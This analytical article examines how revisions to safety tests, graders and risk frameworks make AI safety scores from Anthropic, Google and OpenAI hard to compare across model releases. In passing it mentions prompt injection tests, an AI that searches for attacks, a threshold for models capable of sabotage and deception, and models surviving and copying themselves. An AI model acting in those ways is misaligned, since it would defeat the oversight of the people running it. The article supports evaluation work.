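Anthropic's harder test had no prompts about illegal substances, so if that new category caused the gap, the two models should score about the same on this test. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%, a difference of 0.05 percentage points, which is within the combined margin of error of about 0.16.

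The harder test also shows how much the choice of categories can matter. Mythos Preview scored 1.3 points better on it than on the standard test, so someone who saw only the two scores would think the harder test was the easier one.

Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, which weakens the check. On the standard test, the two models differed by 0.73 points in English and by 1.2 to 1.8 points in each of the other six languages. Equal scores in English are therefore less reassuring than equal scores across all seven languages would be.

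Anthropic published separate scores for three other categories, and these do include every language:

| Category | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.58% (±0.15) | 99.41% (±0.22) |
| Disordered eating | 98.20% (±0.45) | 98.55% (±0.41) |
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | 99.87% (±0.08) | 99.86% (±0.12) |

All of these differences are within the margin of error. They cover only three categories, but together with the harder test they make it likely that Mythos Preview was about as safe as Opus 4.6 outside the new category. Mythos Preview was clearly worse in the new category. The old test could not have detected this weakness, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss the lower score as an effect of the revision.

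### The split and the merger

The other two changes in April probably moved the overall score less but matter to anyone following a single category. Anthropic's old self-harm set included a smaller group of prompts about disordered eating, on which models do worse. Moving those prompts out raises the self-harm score.

For example, suppose a fifth of the old set was about disordered eating. Based on its scores on the new sets, Mythos Preview would have scored about 99.30% on the old one (0.8 × 99.58 + 0.2 × 98.20). After the split, it scores 99.58% on self-harm, so the failure rate under that heading drops by 40%, from 0.70% to 0.42%, without any change in the model's behavior.

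The split also gives disordered eating more influence on the overall score. If categories count equally, those prompts went from a fifth of one category to a whole category. Merging the two child safety sets halved the weight of child safety, if each set had previously counted as a full category. Models make very few errors on child safety, so this would lower the overall score slightly, by roughly 0.1 points for Mythos Preview.

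Anthropic said the new child safety set also covers more than the two old ones, so combining the two old scores would only roughly match the new score.

### New graders for self-harm

In April, Anthropic replaced its single grader for conversations about suicide and self-harm with two, one for each. Its staff had noticed that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes delayed referring people to crisis services and sometimes used language that validated their reluctance to seek help. The new graders were meant to account for these problems better.

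The score for conversations, called the appropriate response rate, is the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. With the new graders, Mythos Preview scored 94%, Sonnet 4.6 76% and Opus 4.6 64%. The 30-point difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is about twice its combined margin of error, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the retest, readers would have had to compare a score from the new graders with one from the old grader.

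The comparison breaks down in the next cards. These are the scores from April and from the September 1 card, all without the standing instructions that Anthropic's Claude.ai website adds to every conversation:

| Model line | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 94% (Mythos Preview) | 54% (Mythos 5) |
| Sonnet | 76% (Sonnet 4.6) | 63% (Sonnet 5) |
| Opus | 64% (Opus 4.6) | 69% (Opus 5) |

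The Mythos line appears to have gone from handling almost every conversation well to failing in nearly half. The margins of error are wide, 7 points for Mythos Preview and 14 for Mythos 5, but not wide enough to explain a 40-point drop. Either the newer model is much worse or the test became much harder. Anthropic notes in September that earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of updates to the evaluations.

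A harder test alone would tend to lower scores in all three lines, yet the Opus score rose slightly, so part of the Mythos decline may be real. But Opus 5 may also have improved enough to offset a harder test. Running Mythos Preview on the September version would have largely settled the question. A score near 94% would suggest that the decline came from the newer model, and a score near 54% would suggest that it came from the test.

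The simulated user in a conversation test can change, as well as the grader. A Claude model writes the simulated user's messages from a description of the user's aims and tactics, and in September that model was Opus 4.6. If Anthropic replaces it with a more persuasive model, the test becomes harder even though the scenarios and grading rules stay the same.

### A replacement for the influence operations test

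In September, Anthropic replaced a whole test. The old one covered influence operations and platform manipulation, including fake accounts, coordinated bot networks and campaigns posing as grassroots movements. The new one includes those topics in broader scenarios. It also covers requests that look like ordinary work, such as debugging code, editing text or sorting posts, where the user's deceptive purpose emerges over several messages.

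The grading also became stricter. A response now counts as harmful if it gives partial help toward a harmful outcome, even if the model stops before completing the request.

The new test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, or 160 in all. Suppose a model gives no harmful help in 120 conversations, partial help in 24 and full help in 16. If the old criteria accepted partial help, the model would score 90% under them (144 ÷ 160). The same conversations would score 75% under the new criteria (120 ÷ 160).

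In one of Anthropic's own examples, the grade could depend on this rule. Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but refused to write the coordinated posting schedule and the invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic's policy experts cited this as a case of the model refusing the most harmful steps, but a strict grader might count the messaging as partial help toward a deceptive campaign.

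Anthropic changed the scenarios and the grading at the same time, so even testing the same model on both versions would show only the combined effect of the two changes. Grading the new conversations a second time under the old criteria, a form of double coding, would separate the two effects. With 160 conversations per model, this would be a small job.

Because there are few scenarios, each one also has a large effect on the score. A model that mishandles one scenario in all ten conversations loses more than six points. A new model's score could fall by that much because of a single weakness, and the next revision could remove the scenario that exposed it.

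Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had regressed in influence operations compared with Opus 5. Opus 5 came out in July, before the new test existed, so a fair comparison requires a new score for Opus 5 in place of its July influence operations score.

The same applies to conversations about tracking and surveillance, where Opus 5.5 also regressed. Anthropic had updated that test for the release of Sonnet 5 in June, to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors". The April and September results therefore come from different tests in at least two categories.

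### The same model in successive cards

If the same model appears in two cards, the difference between its scores shows how much the test changed for that model, apart from chance. The overall harmless response rates from April and September 1 have no such overlap:

| Model | April card | September 1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.53% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | – |
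| Mythos 5 | – | 97.09% |
| Fable 5 | – | 96.94% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 96.67% |
| Opus 5 | – | 96.34% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 94.67% |

Every model in the September column scored lower than every model in the April column. The lowest failure rate was 0.73% in April and 2.91% in September, four times as high. Because Anthropic dropped all three of the April models from the comparison, readers can't tell from these two columns whether Claude models became much more willing to help with harmful requests in five months, the test changed, or both.

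Cards published between April and September allow the two results to be linked roughly. When Sonnet 5 came out in June, Anthropic judged its overall performance on the safeguards tests comparable to that of Sonnet 4.6. If this was also true of the harmless response rate, the two models were about equally safe, and most of the 1.86-point difference between Sonnet 4.6's 98.53% in April and Sonnet 5's 96.67% in September came from changes in the test. But "comparable" might cover a difference of a point. Separating changes in the test from differences between the models would take three comparisons: Sonnet 4.6's scores in April and June to measure the first change in the test, the two models' scores in June to measure the difference between them, and Sonnet 5's scores in June and September to measure the second change in the test.

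The link would be weaker for other models. The new category affected Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview very differently in April, and a correction based on the Sonnets might be just as wrong for the Mythos line. In July, Anthropic also described Opus 5 as performing comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which provides a second, similarly loose link.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and the one for Opus 5 in July. Under its September table, Anthropic states that results for previous models differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates." The September scores of 97.09% for Mythos 5 and 96.34% for Opus 5 are therefore the ones to compare with Fable 5.1's, rather than the scores in the earlier cards.

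The phrase omits nearly all the information a reader would need to compare scores across cards. Anthropic may have replaced prompts, changed the grader or reweighted the categories, and each would affect the scores differently. If it replaced leaked or outdated prompts with similar ones, the old and new scores might still be roughly comparable, but a stricter grader would create a clear break. The note also doesn't say which models' scores changed most, or in which direction. Anthropic described the larger revisions of April and September in some detail. The routine ones may be individually small, but several in the same direction can add up over a year of frequent releases.

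Large differences are less likely to be due to chance, and the September table shows how much scores can vary by chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards, so their scores of 96.94% and 97.09% are in effect two measurements of one model. The 0.15-point difference is within the margin of error.

### How sound the comparison is within a card

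A table is good evidence of which model did better when every model answers the same questions and the same grader scores every answer. Google makes similar comparisons when it reports a new model's results relative to an earlier one. Anthropic's tables have the advantage of giving each model's own score, but a few details in them need careful reading.

Some Claude models can answer immediately or reason at length first, which Anthropic calls thinking. In April, Mythos Preview scored 98.33% without thinking and 97.35% with it, and its overall score is the average of the two. By September, Anthropic was averaging the two modes only for models that offer users both. For models that always think, such as Fable 5.1, it reported the thinking score alone. Under that rule, Mythos Preview would have scored about half a percentage point lower if it had offered only the thinking mode. The rule reflects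 how people use each model, but part of the gap between two models' scores can come from which modes they offer.

Fable 5.1 also seems to have been tested on fewer prompts than Opus 5. Its margin of error is 0.73 points, compared with 0.16 for Opus 5. If these are ordinary 95% margins for independent prompts, Fable 5.1 answered about 3,600 prompts and Opus 5 about 53,000. The smaller sample is fine unless its mix of categories and languages is different, in which case the comparison has the same problem as one across a revision. The 1.67-point gap between the two models is more than twice its combined margin of error, so sampling error alone is unlikely to have caused it.

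The ranking of models depends heavily on whether they are tested with the standing instructions used on Claude.ai. Fable 5.1 has the lowest score of the five models without the instructions, at 94.67%, but scores 99.53% with them, almost level with Fable 5, the best of the four models that Anthropic offers on the site. The instructions cut Fable 5.1's failures by about nine-tenths. Opus 5 scores lowest of those four, at 98.54%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both sets of scores, since a company that wanted to show progress could choose the more flattering one. A long series would need to use the same setting throughout, and the Claude.ai scores would also change whenever Anthropic rewrote the instructions.

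### Illegal substances after April

Anthropic said it added the illegal substances category to drive improvement and measure it over time. So far, the comparisons within its cards do not show much improvement. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5, and Anthropic attributed most of the gap to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. With 16 equally weighted categories, that means Fable 5.1's failure rate on illegal substances was at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's. Anthropic then reported that Opus 5.5 also scored slightly below Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances.

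Three new models in six months thus did worse than an earlier model in this category, each time on a test run on both models. This is fairly strong evidence of a persistent weakness, and it doesn't depend on comparing scores from different cards. But we can't tell from these comparisons whether the weakness is growing. Opus 5 may have been much better than Mythos Preview, so Fable 5.1 could have been worse than Opus 5 but still better than Mythos Preview.

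The failures may also be milder than the term suggests. Anthropic grades these responses conservatively, and many of those it marked as harmful discouraged drug use. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to give a dose for an injection but then explained how to inject more safely. If the grader accepted such harm reduction advice, the same responses would score higher, and the gap between the models would probably be smaller. If Anthropic relaxes its grading rule, it will need to grade some old responses under both the old and new rules. Otherwise the category, which it created to track improvement, will show an improvement that didn't happen.

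Anthropic keeps releasing new models to compare, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If each system card gave the failure rate on illegal substances for every model it covers, including at least one from the previous card, readers could see whether the newer models are closing the gap.

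## Google's and OpenAI's model reports

Google and OpenAI also retest some earlier models when they release a new one. OpenAI publishes a score for each model. Google publishes only the difference between the new model and one earlier model, so readers can't tell how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

### Changes without levels

Google reports five automated tests in the model cards for its Gemini models. Three measure breaches of its safety policies: in text, in several languages and in answers about images. The fourth measures tone, and the fifth measures unjustified refusals of borderline requests. These are the changes, in percentage points, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026):

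| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro against Gemini 3.0 Pro (February) | Gemini 3.8 Flash against Gemini 3.7 Flash (September) | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +0.10 | −0.4 | Lower |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11 | +5.4 | Lower |
| Image safety | −0.33 | 0.0 | Lower |
| Tone | +0.02 | +0.2 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08 | +1.1 | Lower |

In the February card, Google did not state which direction was better. It marked improvements in green and called the figures increases or decreases "in performance", so a reader could read +0.10 as a gain. The change was almost certainly a small loss, because Google labeled it "non-egregious", its term for failures that are not serious. Google wrote in its summary that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on safety, although results on two of the three safety tests were slightly worse.

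The size of a change is hard to judge without the underlying rates. Google wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash had "regressed slightly" in languages other than English, where its score rose by 5.4 points. That rise is fairly small if the failure rate went from 40% to 45.4%, but if it went from 2% to 7.4%, failures nearly quadrupled. If the score is a simple failure rate, readers can work out only that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed at least 5.4% of the multilingual test, because its predecessor's rate could not have been below zero.

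Google adds that staff reviewed the losses by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. This finding is reassuring about the losses, but it also casts doubt on the gains, because a drop in false alarms can produce an apparent improvement.

When a grader wrongly flags harmless answers, the difference between two models' failure rates can be more accurate than the rates themselves. Suppose the true rates are 6% and 2%, and the grader flags 10% of each model's harmless answers. The measured rates are 15.4% and 11.8%, both far too high, but the gap is 3.6 percentage points, close to the true 4. This is a good reason to publish the difference as well as the rates.

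Google also warns that its results are "not directly comparable" with those in previous cards, because it has improved the tests. It says it refines the automated grading to reduce false positives and negatives, and updates the questions to keep them balanced. These aims are sensible, but the same warning has appeared word for word since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), with no indication of which tests changed.

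Google may have changed what its tone test measures. Until August 2026, it described the test as measuring the tone of a model's refusals, but in September it wrote "responses" instead. The test may now cover every answer, or Google may only have reworded the description.

A change in harm categories would be even harder to spot. Google's safety policies cover six areas, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, but the cards report no results for any of them. A reader starting from the Gemini 3.8 Flash card has to follow references back through five earlier cards to find the list of areas.

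### Why the changes do not add up

Google has published a card for each step in its Flash line, so it is tempting to add the changes together. The table does this, with figures for the intermediate models from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026):

| New model | Compared with | Text safety | Multilingual safety |
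|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 |
| Sum | | −7.58 | −3.03 |

The sum suggests that Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the text test is 7.58 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But none of these cards compares the two models directly, and the tests may have changed at every step.

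Call the failure rates of three successive models A₁, A₂ and A₃ on one test, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ on its replacement. The first card gives A₂ − A₁ and the second gives B₃ − B₂. Their sum is:

(A₂ − A₁) + (B₃ − B₂)

The real difference between models 3 and 1 on the new test is B₃ − B₁, which equals (B₂ − B₁) + (B₃ − B₂). Subtracting this from the sum leaves the error:

error = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

The error is zero if the gap between models 1 and 2 is the same on both tests, even if the scores themselves differ. A new test that is five points harder for both models therefore adds no error, but one that is harder for one model than for the other does. Anthropic's new category of illegal substances, for example, affected two of its models very differently.

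In this invented example, the second test adds a category that model 2 handles badly:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 9% (never run) |
| Model 2 | 6% | 12% |
| Model 3 | 7% (never run) | 9% |

The first card reports a change of −4 points and the second a change of −3, for a total of −7. But model 3 is only 3 points better than model 1 on test A, and no better on test B.

Price statisticians have a similar problem. What people buy changes, so many price indexes regularly update the weight of each good and multiply together the changes from one period to the next. Suppose a shopper spends equal amounts on coffee and tea, and coffee goes on sale at half price. The index falls from 100 to 75. During the sale, coffee takes up three-quarters of the shopper's spending. When the sale ends, the price of coffee doubles. Because coffee now has a weight of three-quarters, the index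 rises by 75%, to 131, although both prices are back where they started. Economists call this error chain drift.

If a company adds questions because its current model fails them, a chained safety series is likely to drift toward apparent progress, because it counts each repair but misses the decline that came before it. In the example, model 2 became worse in the new category before anyone tested that category, so no card recorded the decline, but the second card recorded the repair. Google does not explain how it chooses new questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether its series drifts in this way.

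Random errors build up too. If each link has an independent error of the same size, the error in a sum of five links is about 2.2 times (√5) the error in one link. Google publishes no margins of error for these tests.

A chain's length depends more on the number of releases than on the time it covers. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its index of these reports, dates the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash only 20 days apart.

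Google could measure the drift by running Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tests it used in September and comparing the result with the sum. It already uses a fixed reference in one part of its testing. Specialists who probe models by hand compared each of the last four Flash models in the table with Gemini 3.1 Pro on issues outside the strict policies. But Google reports only that they found no egregious concerns, and gives no figures that would show a trend.

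### OpenAI's changing test sets

OpenAI gives a score for each harm category, so readers can see more of what changed. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) was a public results page meant to make performance easier to follow over time. In May 2025, it described two test sets for content that OpenAI's policies prohibit, a standard set and a harder "challenge" set. OpenAI promised to update the page periodically and to replace tests that no longer showed meaningful differences, but it did not commit there to keeping the results of the tests it replaced.

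By April 2026, when it published the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI was reporting a newer set of evaluations called Production Benchmarks, based on difficult conversations from actual use. OpenAI said its earlier Standard evaluations had become relatively saturated, meaning most models scored so high that the tests could hardly tell them apart.

More revisions followed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

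| Card | Revision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | Dropped image tests for illicit behavior and attack planning | Other tests already covered these harms |
| GPT-5.6, July | Merged harassment with hate | The two categories overlapped |
| GPT-5.6, July | Renamed violence "gore" | To distinguish it from requests about violent crime |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Replaced the "not unsafe" score with a safe completion rate, which also covers the model's actions | None stated |
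| GPT-6 Astra, September | Dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions meant to hijack the model | Recent models had saturated them |

Saturation is a good reason to add a harder test but a weaker reason to stop running the old one. A test on which every model scores 99% can't show which is best, but it can still show that a new model is much worse. Running it once per release would take few resources.

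The harder tests are also biased in favor of newer models. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A new model would probably fail some of those cases and others that the old models passed, but the test contains more of the old models' failures. The new model can therefore score better without being safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a separate jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, where it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Testing every model on the same questions removes the break in the series but leaves this bias.

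### The same model in May and August

Two of OpenAI's cards show how far a score can move when the model stays the same. In May 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's everyday model. In August, it tested that model again alongside its replacement, a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The first three columns of figures give the share of answers that were not unsafe, and the last two give changes in percentage points:

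| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card | GPT-5.6 Sol, August card | Change from May card (not valid) | Change within August card (valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 93.4% | 91.3% | 95.9% | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 95.7% | 95.7% | 99.7% | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.6% | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Hate | 82.7% | 100% | 98.2% | +15.5 | −1.8 |
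| Self-harm | 87.8% | 84.4% | 93.4% | +5.6 | +9.0 |
| Gore | 70.3% | 60.4% | 76.5% | +6.2 | +16.1 |

Within the August card, the new model scored slightly lower on hate than the old one. A reader who compared scores across the two cards would instead conclude that the new model was far better. That whole apparent gain came from the old model's score rising by 17.3 points between the cards. GPT-5.3 Instant, which also appears in both cards, rose from 90.4% to 100%.

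The merger of hate and harassment can't easily explain these rises. In the GPT-5.5 card, all four models scored lower on harassment than on hate, so combining the two should have lowered the hate score. OpenAI may have corrected a fault in the grading. In April it had found that GPT-5.5 lost points on hate for translating prohibited content, although its policies allow such translation. A change of 17 points is large for a card in which OpenAI states that scores for earlier models "may vary slightly" from the values at launch. But the same card also includes a clearer warning, first used in July, that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable.

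A valid comparison can still be too imprecise to mean much. All the hate scores in the August card are 100%, 98.2% or 96.5%, the scores that zero, one or two failures in 57 questions would give. If the test is that small, the new model scored lower because of a single answer. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 questions, on which the models would also differ by one answer.

The comparison also depends on the choice of old model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and the August card lists all three versions, which scored 60.4%, 79.7% and 82.7% on gore. The new model scored 76.5%, a large improvement on the first version but a statistically significant decline from the last, which OpenAI used for its own comparison.

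OpenAI's cards generally use the latest version of each earlier model. This lets users compare the new model with the one they have now, but it makes the old model a poor basis for comparing tests. The original version's gore score fell by ten points between the May card and the later one. If OpenAI had listed only the June version, a reader comparing the two cards would have seen the score rise from 70.3% to 82.7% and might have concluded that the test had become easier.

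### Estimates from real conversations

OpenAI also estimates how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the last reply again and labels the results automatically. The Production Benchmarks cannot provide this estimate because they consist of unusually hard cases.

In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. In July, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, or 85% lower. OpenAI had made significant changes to its method between the two reports and warned that the results were not comparable. When it ran both models through the July method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Nearly all of the apparent fall therefore seems to come from the new method or from a different mix of conversations.

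The July comparison found two significant changes. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and prohibited responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual replies. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, so the method can detect only large changes.

Testing on conversations that more closely resemble real use makes these estimates more relevant but harder to compare over time, because people's conversations change. If users make more risky requests, the rate rises even when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI could separate changes in the model from changes in use by keeping one month's conversations, where its privacy rules allow, and running each new model on both that sample and a current one.

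### Overlaps in the GPT-6 reports

OpenAI retested earlier models for the GPT-6 Astra card and reported that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests. OpenAI had switched from a "not unsafe" score to a safe completion rate, but this doesn't undermine the comparison because both models have scores under the new measure. Astra's rate is not comparable with a "not unsafe" score from July, since a model that writes a harmless reply while taking a prohibited action could score differently on the two measures.

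OpenAI replaced its prompt injection tests more carefully, reporting GPT-5.6 results on both the old tests and the new one before dropping the old ones. The GPT-5.6 card published in July reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on one old test and 91.0% on the other. In August, OpenAI added results to the card from GPT-Red, an AI model that searches for new attacks. Results from one model family aren't enough to convert old scores into new ones, but readers can see how the same models did on both the old and new tests.

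OpenAI created another overlap between old and new test versions on September 22, when it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. In the 19 days since the card came out, it had updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and authority. It left Astra's original results in the main text, with a note about the update, and put Astra's scores on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can compare the three models using the appendix, and can compare Astra's two sets of results to see how much the update changed its scores.

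## Risk levels in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies also judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. They give the result as a label, such as "High", "threshold not crossed" or "very low risk", and define the labels in a public safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A model's label can change when the company rewrites its framework, even if the model stays the same.

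Risk labels only have an order, unlike the harmful-request scores in system cards, which are percentages. High is worse than medium, but the labels don't show by how much, so no comparability ratio can convert old labels into new ones. Double coding still works because a company can judge the same model under both the old and new definitions.

The risk level a company assigns to a model depends partly on judgment. OpenAI called its first thresholds speculative, and its current framework combines test results with "holistic judgment". In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its newest model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, which left the company relying more on trends and staff impressions. Two careful panels could therefore assign the same model different risk levels under the same definitions.

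### OpenAI's levels in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels (low, medium, high and critical) in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below.

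OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) dropped the Low and Medium risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role. It kept High and Critical for three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting levels. Two parts of model autonomy, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself, also became research categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

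The definitions of the remaining levels changed too. This table lists some abilities whose label differs between the two versions, going by the wording of the definitions:

| What the model can do | 2023 level | 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts create a known biological threat | Medium | None |
| Enable an expert to develop a new but weak biological threat | High | None |
| Enable anyone, even without training, to create a known biological threat | Critical | High |
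| Enable someone with basic training to create a radiological threat | High | None (research category) |
| Write as persuasively as a typical newspaper op-ed | Medium | None (category dropped) |
| Survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction | Critical | None (research category) |
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |

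Most of these abilities moved down or lost their level, but the one in cybersecurity moved up. A single rule such as "old High equals new High" would therefore be wrong in both directions.

The meaning of a released model's level also changed. In 2023, OpenAI could not release a model rated high after safeguards. Since 2025, the level has described only what a model can do, and OpenAI may release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Comparing "medium" on an older released model with "High" on a newer one may therefore mean comparing a rating after safeguards with one that doesn't account for them. The older model's rating before safeguards is more comparable to the newer model's level.

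OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not meet the new criteria, which include severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of influence operations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this reasoning and pointed to the 2023 critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a model that writes good op-eds, but much weaker for a model at the critical level, which OpenAI itself had called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Because the persuasion ratings ended, a later model could become far more persuasive without its risk ratings reflecting the change.

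### A model near the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute said in December that its own tests supported the rating.

A model meets the Critical definition if it can do either of two things. The first is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal, and this wording has not changed since 2023. The second is to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. In 2023 the model had to do this across all software projects, but since 2025 "many hardened real-world critical systems" have been enough. Astra would have been Critical in 2023 too if it meets the first criterion, but if it meets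 only the second, its label is partly a result of the revision.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so redefining Critical could affect whether work on a model may continue. Publishing Astra's level under both versions would show whether the rewrite had changed it.

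OpenAI may also come to rely less on risk levels. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any major training run continues, and said the company was working on a framework for them. Such arguments can be more informative than a risk level, but they are harder to compare between models.

### Anthropic's third version

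Older versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3. The term "AI Safety Level" described both models and safeguards in 2023, but only safeguards from October 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. Anthropic still had to address whether a model crossed each threshold, but it put more weight on an overall judgment of risk, such as "low". It also replaced several thresholds and began publishing regular Risk Reports. These changes make it hard to track a single danger, as the case of Claude Opus 4.6 shows.

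On February 10, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's safety framework replaced that threshold with one for sabotage. The new threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and deception to make serious sabotage plausible.

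| Model | Old threshold, AI R&D-4 | New threshold, sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed | Probably crossed, but Anthropic did not name it |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No longer in force | Crossed |

The change of definition was probably enough by itself to change the verdict from "not crossed" in February to "crossed" in April. In a footnote to the April card, Anthropic said it believed the new threshold would include "several past models". Opus 4.6 was probably one of them, because it was the most capable model in Anthropic's latest Risk Report. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would think the newer model had passed a danger point that the older one had not.

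That remains an inference because there is no named verdict for Opus 4.6. There is also no verdict on Mythos Preview under the old rule, so readers can't tell whether it could automate entry-level research, which Opus 4.6 could not do. The practical loss was smaller, because Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the old threshold and had already written a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

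Another complication is that the new threshold depends partly on use, so a model could cross it simply because staff began to rely on the model more.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon, and its definition has hardly changed since version 3.0. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the new wording:

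| | CB-2 from February 2026 | CB-2 from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model gives | Significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | Replaces scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit a world-leading specialist |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The revision raised the level of help a model must provide to reach the threshold but lowered the level of harm required. A model that could replace a specialist in developing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new threshold, while one that significantly helped a team develop a far more harmful weapon, without replacing a specialist, would cross only the old one.

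For Mythos Preview, the documents come close to double coding. Anthropic admitted in April that, on a very literal reading of the old wording, this model and many others already gave significant help because they made people more productive. It instead applied a narrower test, whether the model provided something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview did not. In May, Anthropic added much the same test to the policy, so Mythos Preview would probably get the same verdict under the new wording, although Anthropic has not confirmed this for the lower damage requirement.

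Anthropic had good reason to rewrite the rule, even though its model had arguably broken it, because a threshold that many ordinary models cross is a poor indicator of danger. Anthropic also disclosed the problem before it changed the text. September's verdict that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 is reasonably comparable with April's, since both rely largely on experts who found the models weak at original scientific ideas and strategic judgment.

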